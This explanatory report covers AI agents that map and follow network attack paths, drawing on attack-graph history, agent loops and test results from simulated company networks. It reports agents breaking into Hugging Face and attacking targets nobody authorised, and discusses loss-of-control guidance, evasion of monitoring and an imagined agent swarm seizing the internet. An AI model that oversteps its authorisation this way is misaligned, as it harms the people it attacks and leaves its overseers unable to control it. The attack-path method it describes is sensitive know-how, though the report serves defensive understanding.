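# AI models that map attack paths: is the threat uncontrollable or manageable?

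## What is the dispute about?

In AI attack-path finding, an artificial intelligence model works out a route into a computer network and follows it to a goal, such as control of the administrators' accounts. The most capable models can now do this without human help, at least in tests. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reported that two models from the American company OpenAI had taken over a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. The models used routes that nobody had planted for them (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

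People who know the field disagree about what follows from this. Some heads of AI companies and some politicians think the danger is growing faster than anyone's ability to contain it. Many professional network defenders think it is serious but familiar, and that the measures against it already exist. Others think the evidence does not yet justify the alarm. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, because "uncontrollable" has two quite different meanings and people shift between them.

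### The basic terms

The AI models in this dispute are large language models, programs that have learned to write text and computer code by training on enormous quantities of both. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, "general-purpose" meaning that the same model that attacks a network can also draft a letter.

A burglary can illustrate the security terms. Suppose the fire door at the back of an accountancy firm does not latch unless somebody pulls it hard. The faulty latch is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to get past the security. In computing, the flaw is in a piece of software or in the way somebody has set it up. Wedging the door open as an employee leaves is an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to get in without permission. In computing, an exploit is usually code. If the fault is in the latch's design, and no replacement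 part exists when the burglar first exploits the fault, the flaw is a zero-day.

Discovering a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against treating them as a single skill, since a model can improve a lot at one and only a little at the other.

The fire door lets the burglar into a corridor with an unlocked cleaner's cupboard. The cupboard holds a key to the manager's office, and the manager's desk holds the key to the room where the files are kept. An attack path is a sequence of steps like this, from the attacker's starting point to the goal, in which each step makes the next possible. A caretaker who inspected only the cupboard would probably call it a minor matter. Real networks have the same problem. Epoch AI reports that two of the companies that tried Claude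 Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, noticed that it could chain several low-severity flaws into one serious exploit.

The last term is agent. A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It issues a command to a software tool, reads the result, and decides on the next command, without a human directing each step. An agent is like a burglar with no map of the building, only the instruction to bring back the files. He tries a door, sees what happens, and decides what to try next.

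### 2026 in outline

The dispute became public in April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners and said it had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. That same month AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and other laboratories later disclosed incidents of their own. According to Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter in August stating that the world had a limited window, perhaps only months, to strengthen its security. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of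 its cyber capability scale; SecurityWeek reported that this level obliges the company to add safeguards before release. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came in mid-November. AISI reported its result on the simulated network, which it calls Zero Energy, on 1 December, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer", as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

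### Two meanings of "uncontrollable"

One meaning of "uncontrollable" is that people misuse the model to do harm and nobody can stop them. The model does what its user asks, and the failure is in letting that user have access to it. The attack that disrupted the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in late November may be an example. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, though IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the government has named neither the tools nor the attackers and the investigation is still running.

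The other meaning is loss of control, where the model itself goes beyond what anyone authorised. The standard example is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. No criminal or customer was involved, so vetting customers would not have prevented it.

The line between the two is a little blurry. In October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on loss-of-control incidents at AI developers. An executive of the security company Mitiga complained in TechRadar (*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*) that the guidance's definition of such incidents leaves out any case where an outsider has tricked the agent with planted instructions, because the agent was then still following instructions.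 To the company that owns the agent, such a case would look much like a loss of control.

The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Developers guard against misuse with what this report calls model safeguards: refusals, filters, account monitoring and restricted access. To guard against loss of control, they need to limit an agent's permissions, cut it off from the internet during tests, and monitor what it does. Success at one is little evidence of success at the other. Public debate often misses this. Burnham used the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which looks like misuse, to reinforce his case that humans must keep control of AI systems. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, he told the same parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", by which he meant AI systems that build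 their own successors. Criminal misuse of a capable tool is a serious problem, but it is little evidence about whether that point is near.

### Direct and indirect threats

A second distinction is between direct threats, where the model carries out the attack, and indirect threats, where it helps a human do so. OpenAI's "Critical" level describes a direct threat. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems (those configured to recommended security practice, with few avoidable weaknesses). A model also qualifies if it can devise and execute a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish "given only a high level desired goal".

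Indirect help is harder to measure. The measure is uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than the same attacker would without it. A model that gets stuck halfway through every attack it attempts alone might still save a skilled person a week of work, and a test of the model by itself would miss this. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. The Zero Energy result therefore concerns only the direct threat.

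Much of what real attackers do seems to fall in between. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on defending their networks, has described attackers who connect a model to ordinary hacking tools, so that the model plans steps, examines results and adapts, with a human behind the operation. According to IBTimes UK, the agency's view is that these tools exploited no new kind of weakness and that their only advantages over ordinary attackers were speed, persistence and low cost. The NCSC similarly judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will probably not change attackers' goals but will very probably make attackers faster and more efficient. How reassuring this is depends on how much of the world's security relied on attacks being slow and expensive.

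Misuse can be a direct or an indirect threat, but a model that attacks someone without authority is by definition a direct threat, because there is no human attacker for it to help.

### Four conditions for harm

A model that can break into networks harms nobody just by existing. Four things must all be true before it does:

- The model is good enough to carry out the attack, or to make the difference for a human who does.
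- Somebody who wants to attack can get the use of it, with its safeguards absent or beaten.
- The target is weak enough for an attack of that quality to succeed.
- The defenders respond too slowly to stop the attack before the damage is done.

AISI made nearly the same point about its own result. It noted that a real attacker would face safeguards and monitoring on the model, would first have to get into the network, and would then have to "avoid or outpace" any team watching the network, as quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Zero Energy is strong evidence on the first condition. It provides no evidence on the second, because AISI switched off the safeguards itself, or on the fourth, because the simulated company had no security operations team (the people and tools that watch a network for intrusions and respond to them).

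The result is suggestive evidence on the third condition. The simulated network was small and unusual in some ways, but it was also better defended than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves. He also said the result does not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

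The main reason for thinking the problem manageable is that all four conditions must hold for the harm to occur, so making any one of them false prevents it. If criminals get hold of a dangerous model, which may be hard to prevent once anyone can download an equally good one, well-maintained networks and quick responses could still stop the harm. But the conditions are not independent. A more capable model turns more networks into weak ones, and a faster one leaves defenders less time, so advances that help meet the first condition also make the third and fourth more likely to hold. Loss of control also changes the second condition. Nobody has to obtain a model that acts on its own, so the question becomes whether the developer has confined it.

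### The three positions

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control.

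The NCSC considers the risk serious but manageable if organisations apply established controls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh wrote that the tools and standards for protecting the country already exist and that only the urgency is new. Johnson (2026), in the CyberScoop article *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, found similar views among security specialists, including Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, former CISA official Matt Hartman and former NCSC head Ciaran Martin. Martin said Amodei's botnet scenario "is not a credible warning".

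Isaac Evans, who founded the software security company Semgrep, thinks public alarm exceeds the evidence. In a May 2026 Reuters analysis, which Insurance Journal ran as *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, he accepted that Mythos Preview was "a real technical advance" but argued that the reaction to it rested on very little knowledge of how such abilities would carry over to real attacks.

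These positions are closer than the headlines make them look. The NCSC also sees the threat as urgent. It published Haigh's remarks as *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and he wants organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Its position depends almost entirely on the condition "provided organisations apply them", and the agency's head, Richard Horne, has said that AI is exposing years of failure to put even basic protections in place, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Someone could therefore agree with all of the NCSC's advice and still expect most organisations to follow it too late.

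Evans was talking about Mythos Preview, and he spoke before the Hugging Face break-in, either Astra model and Zero Energy. His distinction between ability in a laboratory and success in the field still stands, but we can't tell from his remarks how large the gap is for models that came out months later. Everyone here also has a stake in the dispute, except perhaps the government agencies. Anthropic sells frontier models, while Semgrep and SentinelOne sell protection. Amodei himself mentions that people accuse his company of hype.

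The three are also answering somewhat different questions. Amodei's September essay is mostly about loss of control, although in June he had cited Mythos Preview as proof of "very real risks" to cybersecurity, as The Free Press Journal reported. Evans was asking what criminals could do with a new model. The NCSC's advice is for network owners, and most of it would be the same whether the intruder was a gang, a gang using a model, or a model that had evaded its developer's restrictions. Amodei and the NCSC could both be right, because good defences might keep most attackers out of most networks in the same year that a developer loses control of its own agents.

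## How does a model find and follow an attack path?

A model inside a network has to work out what it can reach from where it is, and then what it could reach from each of those places, whether a criminal is directing it or it is acting on its own. Security researchers have drawn these routes since the 1990s in diagrams called attack graphs, mostly to help defenders.

### The attack graph

An attack graph consists of nodes and edges. A node is a state of access, meaning what the attacker controls at a given moment, such as an ordinary employee's account on a particular computer. An edge is a step from one state to another. An attack path is a route through the graph.

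Take an invented company, Pellow Garden Furniture, which sells benches through a website and pays an outside contractor to look after its computers. An attacker wants its payroll records. The graph has five nodes: being outside on the internet, controlling the web server, controlling the sales clerk's account, controlling the administrator's account, and reading the payroll. With made-up odds of success, the edges are:

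- Outside to web server: the website runs old software with a known flaw (50%).
- Web server to clerk's account: the clerk reuses a password that is also stored on the server (60%).
- Outside to clerk's account: the clerk falls for a deceptive email (20%).
- Clerk's account to administrator's account: the contractor left a password in a shared folder (80%).
- Administrator's account to payroll: administrators can open everything (100%).

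Two paths lead to the payroll. The path through the web server has four steps and succeeds 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = 24% of the time. The path through the email has three steps but succeeds 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 16% of the time. The longer path is better for the attacker, which would be hard to see from a list of Pellow's faults.

Swiler and Phillips (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, described software that would draw such graphs automatically. They worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and credited the basic idea to Fred Cohen, also of Sandia. Their design takes three inputs: a library of generic attack steps with the conditions that each one needs, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and tools. The program can start from the goal and work backwards, adding an edge wherever the conditions for a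 step hold. To find the likeliest path, it replaces each probability *p* with a cost of −log *p*. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the likeliest path is the one with the lowest total cost, and any standard shortest-route algorithm can find it. (This assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently of each other, which they often don't.)

Early tools for mapping attack paths scaled poorly. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) cites one that took two hours to analyse a network of five machines with eight exploits, and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. The paper made the problem far smaller by assuming that no step an attacker takes rules out another, so the attacker never needs to backtrack. Even so, *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005)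 found no system that had analysed a network of more than 20 machines, while large organisations had 10,000 or more.

Lippmann and Ingols also found that somebody had to enter the conditions and effects of each attack step by hand, because the public databases described vulnerabilities in prose that the programs couldn't use. Each step could take from ten minutes to hours.

A language model has a rough knowledge of attack steps from the many written descriptions in its training data, and it can read the documentation of software it doesn't know. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), says that older attack-graph tools followed rules under human supervision and generalised poorly to unfamiliar networks, while an agent can connect observation directly to action.

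The older tools needed a full description of the network before they could compute the graph and pick a route, whereas an agent usually starts with one node and discovers the edges by trying them.

### The agent's loop

Suppose an agent already controls Pellow's web server and has instructions to reach the payroll. It first looks at what is on the machine and which other machines respond to it. It finds a stored password and guesses that someone on the staff uses the same one elsewhere. It tests the guess by trying to log in as the sales clerk, and sees that the login is refused.

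The refusal may mean that the password is wrong, or that it is right but the clerk's account doesn't accept connections from the web server. So the agent revises its hypothesis and looks for a test that would distinguish between these explanations. It records what it tried and learned, and the loop starts again.

Researchers call this design "reason and act". AISI used a standard agent of this type for The Last Ones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The loop itself is simple, and strong agents differ from weak ones mainly in how good their hypotheses are and how well the model interprets failures.

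Zero Energy was a harder test of this than earlier simulations because it had no planted route for a model to recognise. AISI, quoted by Help Net Security, said the Astra models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds, relying on another outlet's summary, that the NCSC had reviewed the network's design without finding a complete route to the goal. If that is right, the models found a path that expert reviewers had missed, although a misconfigured router gave them a better start than AISI intended.

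Revising is probably the hardest part of the loop. An agent may abandon a path that would have worked or waste effort on a dead end. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) lists the decision to switch paths among the demands that test the limits of current models. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) recounts that two researchers, Happe and Cito, watched agents go "down rabbit holes" because the agents had no view of the whole network.

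### Harness, memory and token budget

The software around a model, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, passes the model's commands to the tools, returns their output, keeps records and ends the run when the budget runs out. Test scores therefore measure the model and harness together. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI systems on simulated company networks, and the best was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, the company's harness for programming work.

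One of the harness's main jobs is managing memory. A model can use only a limited amount of text for each decision, its context window, and an attack produces more text at every step. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) identifies this as a central difficulty for long tasks. A harness can replace old history with a summary, as AISI's did on The Last Ones. It can also keep a separate record of the machines, accounts and dead ends found so far. *Thinking in Graphs* argues that this record must sit outside the model, and stores it as an attack graph that the agent builds as it goes and the model can query.

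Memory may no longer be the main obstacle. Some of the evidence that models lose track during long attacks comes from work on PentestGPT, a system presented in 2024. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compared an older PentestGPT set-up with a newer autonomous harness running Claude, and tested whether a record of the areas already explored would help. In the autonomous trials, the failure the record was meant to prevent never happened. The study suggests that planning may now be the main limit on long attacks. That fits fairly well with agents going down rabbit holes, since an agent can remember every detail of a dead end and still keep pursuing it.

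The token budget sets how long the agent can keep trying. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and models use tokens both when they read and when they write. AISI found that models solved about 8% of the narrow cybersecurity tasks it studied only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks needed up to 50 million. A tester who stopped at one million would have recorded all of them as tasks the models couldn't do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. A larger budget lets the agent repeat the loop more times, so it helps most where the agent can learn from each failure.

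### The arithmetic of long chains

The better path into Pellow's payroll has four steps, while The Last Ones has 32. If each of the 32 steps independently succeeds 97% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.97³² of the time, or about 38%. Raising the success rate to 99% per step nearly doubles the chance of finishing, to about 72.5%.

An attacker may also be able to try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 38% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.62³, or about 76%.

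| Success rate of each step | All 32 steps succeed | At least one of three attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 10% |
| 95% | 19% | 48% |
| 97% | 38% | 76% |
| 99% | 72.5% | 98% |

A model that succeeds at 99% of steps is much more likely to complete a long chain than one that succeeds at 97%, even though a test of single steps would barely separate them. This may partly explain why models have gone from hopeless to reliable at long attacks within a few releases, without any single skill improving dramatically.

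The same arithmetic shows the value of noticing mistakes. Suppose each step works only 90% of the time, but the agent recognises a failure and can retry the step once with the same odds. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3% to 72.5%. Restarting the whole attack twice would raise it only to 10%.

Treating attack steps as equal and independent is a fairly crude simplification, because many steps in a real attack are trivial and a few are very hard. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. If all steps were equally hard, the failed attempts of a model with a 30% chance of finishing would average only about 12. The actual failed attempts probably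 got further because a few hard steps late in the chain stopped most of them.

Assuming that steps and attempts are independent can make these estimates too low or too high. If all 32 steps require the same skill, a model that has it will tend to pass them all, and could complete the chain far more than 38% of the time. But if a model fails because it lacks some knowledge, it will probably fail at the same step on the second and third attempts, and 76% is too optimistic. A network may also offer several paths, so that one failed step doesn't end the attack. Testers have to measure how reliability falls with length. In May, AISI said that its narrow tasks were too short to show how sharply the newest models' performance would decline on longer ones.

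### What holds a model back

The attacker doesn't see the graph. Lippmann and Ingols warned that scanning a network from one machine can miss many of the connections between machines, because firewalls treat different senders differently. An agent that has just broken into one machine has the same restricted view. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of missing information by giving some agents hints about the location and type of the flaws, which roughly doubled the best system's success at breaking into web applications. The models they tested predate Astra, so the effect may be smaller now.

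Errors compound in a way that the simple arithmetic leaves out, because a failed step can make later steps harder or impossible. Too many wrong passwords may lock the account, and a clumsy exploit may crash the service that the agent needed. Attack graphs became manageable under the assumption that the attacker never has to backtrack, which rules out such setbacks, and Ammann and colleagues acknowledge that they also don't model attackers who get caught. In Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark built from complete attack scenarios, the testers observe that models commonly do well on individual tasks but then fail to put them in sequence or repair their own errors. Similarly, the older set-up in *Big Enough to Break Out* completed about half the subtasks on machines that it failed to take over.

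Trying different routes to see which ones work can leave traces, and an agent that learns by failing may leave many, but these constrain it only if someone is monitoring for them. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested set off honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to reveal intruders. On The Last Ones, AISI imposed no penalty for setting off alerts, so the models had no reason to avoid detection and we learn little about how well they could avoid it. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a more useful comparison, in which agents attacked a copy of AISI's own cloud systems. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

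Running a model costs too little to deter an attacker who has chosen a valuable target. In the same exercise, one model found a five-step attack for under £150 in tokens, and a typical successful run on Zero Energy cost a few hundred dollars. The cost would add up for someone who attacked thousands of companies in the hope of breaching a few, although such an attacker would presumably pick easier networks that take fewer tokens.

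Some steps require physical access or another person's action, and Swiler and Phillips included both in their graphs. In one of their examples, the attacker can't reach part of the graph without physical access to a machine. Other edges depend on "an unwitting assistant" who runs a malicious program. They guessed that there was a 90% chance somebody would open and run an email attachment. A model can write the email to Pellow's clerk, but it then has to wait for the clerk to act. It also can't enter a locked server room, whereas a criminal gang can send someone. These steps therefore limit a model acting on its own more than they limit people who are using one.

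### Defenders draw the same maps

Before software could draw attack graphs, red teams (groups that attack an organisation with its permission) drew them by hand. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* calls this work tedious, error-prone and impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Organisations still wanted the graphs, because a map of attack paths helps them decide what to fix first.

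At Pellow, updating the website's software would close the 24% path but leave the 16% path open. Removing the contractor's password from the shared folder would close both and would probably take a minute. Defenders call a point like this, where many paths meet, a choke point. Help Net Security's *How AI is reshaping attack path analysis*, which promotes a vendor's product, describes finding choke points as one of the most valuable results of mapping paths.

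Choosing repairs for a large network is a hard mathematical problem. Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, looked for a set of security measures that would keep the attacker from the goal. This problem is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, so they settled for approximate answers. Swiler and Phillips proposed repeatedly picking the defence that makes the most paths too expensive for the attacker per unit of money spent, until no cheap path remains. Attack graphs can also help during an attack. According to Lippmann and Ingols, if alerts arrive in the order of the steps on one path, someone may be following that path, and software can combine many small warnings into one serious one.

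Swiler and Phillips warned that their library of attack steps and their description of the network would be "very valuable tools for the attacker", and hoped that administrators would guard the data. Guarding it gives less protection once an attacker's model can explore and map the network on its own.

Defenders can use the same models, with some advantages. They have permission, don't have to avoid detection, and can give the models the source code and settings that an intruder has to guess at. In its cloud exercise, AISI gave agents the access of an ordinary researcher and asked them to reach data that researchers shouldn't see. The agents found a five-step attack that let one user get into other users' work without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the fault.

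AISI also had a model read the source code and list the problems. This method was the easiest to set up but took up the most of people's time. It produced more "high" and "critical" findings than any other approach, but many were less serious than the model claimed or impossible to exploit in practice, and only the most experienced engineers could sort them. The agents that tried their ideas on the running system gave more conclusive results, because they could rule out any step that failed.

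## What do tests on simulated networks show?

Few organisations would let an AI agent try any attack it could devise on their live systems, so most of the evidence about long attacks comes from simulated networks called cyber ranges. Testers can run the same attack on a range many times and compare how different models perform. But the range's builders decide how hard it is to attack, so a success there is informative about real networks only to the extent that the range resembles them.

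AISI's ranges are especially useful for following progress, because the institute has made them harder as the models improved.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI used to rely on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But these challenges test one skill at a time. AISI notes that a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks.

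The Last Ones was AISI's first attempt to measure that. The range simulates a company network with a planted attack route of 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on its early ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each generation got further than the last on the same token budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount of progress, with no plateau. The person running the attack can get this benefit by spending more money, without any technical skill.

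None of the seven reached the end. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second with two finishes in ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished six times in ten. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that result but puts GPT-5.5's score at three in ten.

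Ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a true completion rate of 45% would complete three or fewer attempts in about a quarter of such tests, and six or more in another quarter. The jump from three to six is therefore fairly weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better.

The Cooling Tower range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs industrial machinery. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. The first version's failure was weak evidence of how well models can attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the equipment.

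In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had been given access to the network, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against good defences. It also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. That turned out to be right, and even an open-weight model has now finished a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

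### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company that makes a widely used tool for mapping attack paths in this kind of network.

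The network runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. It has separate "forests" for the corporate side, network management and research, each with its own accounts and administrators. Help Net Security lists some of the protections. Staff log in through single sign-on. Administrators do their privileged work on a dedicated workstation, which keeps powerful credentials off the computers where they read email. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic, which makes it hard for an intruder to alter messages or impersonate another machine. Endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each computer, runs automatically.

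The models started on a machine with standard security-testing tools and a connection to the network, but no login for any of the company's domains. AISI told them to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain and gave them no hints. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on a Windows network an intruder can often use it in place of the password. A model had to submit the correct hash to pass, so it could not pass by falsely claiming success. The models had no internet access, and AISI separately monitored their actions to keep them within the limits of the test.

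GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
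| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, also by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 in tokens, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used fewer than the 100 million tokens that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones, so the model didn't succeed merely by using more tokens.

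GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might still fail on this network in further runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, however.

That gap looks much smaller on short tasks. In September, the testing company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that each test a single skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated network attacks, and 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A small difference in reliability at each step can decide whether a model ever completes a long attack, so these scores are consistent with total success for the newer model and total failure for the older one on Zero Energy. The older model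 may also have lacked an ability the range required. The Astra models' work drew on cryptography, operating system internals and network protocol analysis, and AISI describes it as original research.

AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. GPT-6 Astra came out in September and was in use for almost three months before the public learned that it could solve the range. So far AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. Infosecurity Magazine took the results to mean that the Astra models are far better than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That is a reasonable guess, but the scores come from two different ranges.

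### How much do the caveats matter?

AISI spends much of its technical report on caveats. Some hardly affect the result, while others take a lot away from it.

AISI switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. The result is therefore a poor guide to what somebody with an ordinary OpenAI account could achieve, because the public versions have those safeguards on. It applies most directly to people who can use the models without the safeguards, including OpenAI's own staff and anyone who finds a way around them.

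The lack of a security operations team is a much bigger gap. Endpoint protection ran throughout and didn't stop either Astra model, but no person or AI system responded to what it detected. A median run of 15 hours would give an alert team plenty of time to isolate a machine or disable an account. The models also had no team to hide from, and an intruder who must stay quiet will probably work more slowly or give up some paths. Zero Energy's omission of this skill matters more in light of Irregular's results, in which GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on challenges that test evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

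But many companies have nobody watching their networks at night. A run as fast as the best one could start at midnight and finish before 5:30 a.m., and a median run fits easily into a weekend. According to Diario TI, Haigh thinks that defenders could detect attacks like these, but that detection only helps if they react in time.

AISI also turned off virtualization-based security, a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, because it worked badly on simulated computers. Credential Guard keeps password data in an isolated part of a computer's memory so that an intruder who controls the computer can't copy it. Since the goal was to recover a password hash, leaving this protection out may have made the test easier. But Credential Guard doesn't protect the master record of passwords on the servers that run a domain, so it would have blocked some attack paths and left others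 open. Repeating the test with it switched on would show how much its absence mattered, if at all.

The missing security updates matter less. The systems lacked those issued from September onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so the network was at least two months behind. That would be careless for a company with valuable research, but not unusual. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the flaws that the updates fixed and would have had to know of them from training or find them unaided.

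The router error changes what the test measured. AISI had meant the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but the error let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services and the servers that run the domains. In the burglary from the start of this report, the burglar was supposed to begin on the pavement but began in the corridor, still without any keys. Mathur quotes AISI as describing this as a position of "assumed compromise".

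Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of what the models can do after somebody gets them inside a network, but poor evidence that they can get in themselves. The Last Ones had the same limitation. Real intruders often get in with a deceptive email or a stolen password. The error also weakens the NCSC's design review as a benchmark. The reviewers reportedly found no complete route to the goal, but the router worked properly in the design they examined.

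However, the error can't have made the range easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time. The mistake is also realistic. AISI and its partners spent five months building a network to withstand attack, and their own checks missed a fault in the router. Companies with less time and expertise surely have similar faults.

It is less clear whether the size and style of the network made the test easier or harder. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, real users or old systems. AISI acknowledges that this setup is unusual, since most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins and much of their security. The models haven't shown that they can deal with those services in a network like this. A bigger network also has more places to get lost. But old systems and careless users are among the most common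 ways attackers get in, so a larger, messier network might well have been easier to attack.

The goal was also narrow. Recovering an administrator's hash usually gives an intruder control of a domain, but the intruder would still have to find the valuable research, copy it out unnoticed or shut the company down. Defenders would have further chances to intervene during those later stages. I consider the narrow goal a minor weakness, because the hardest part is normally over by then.

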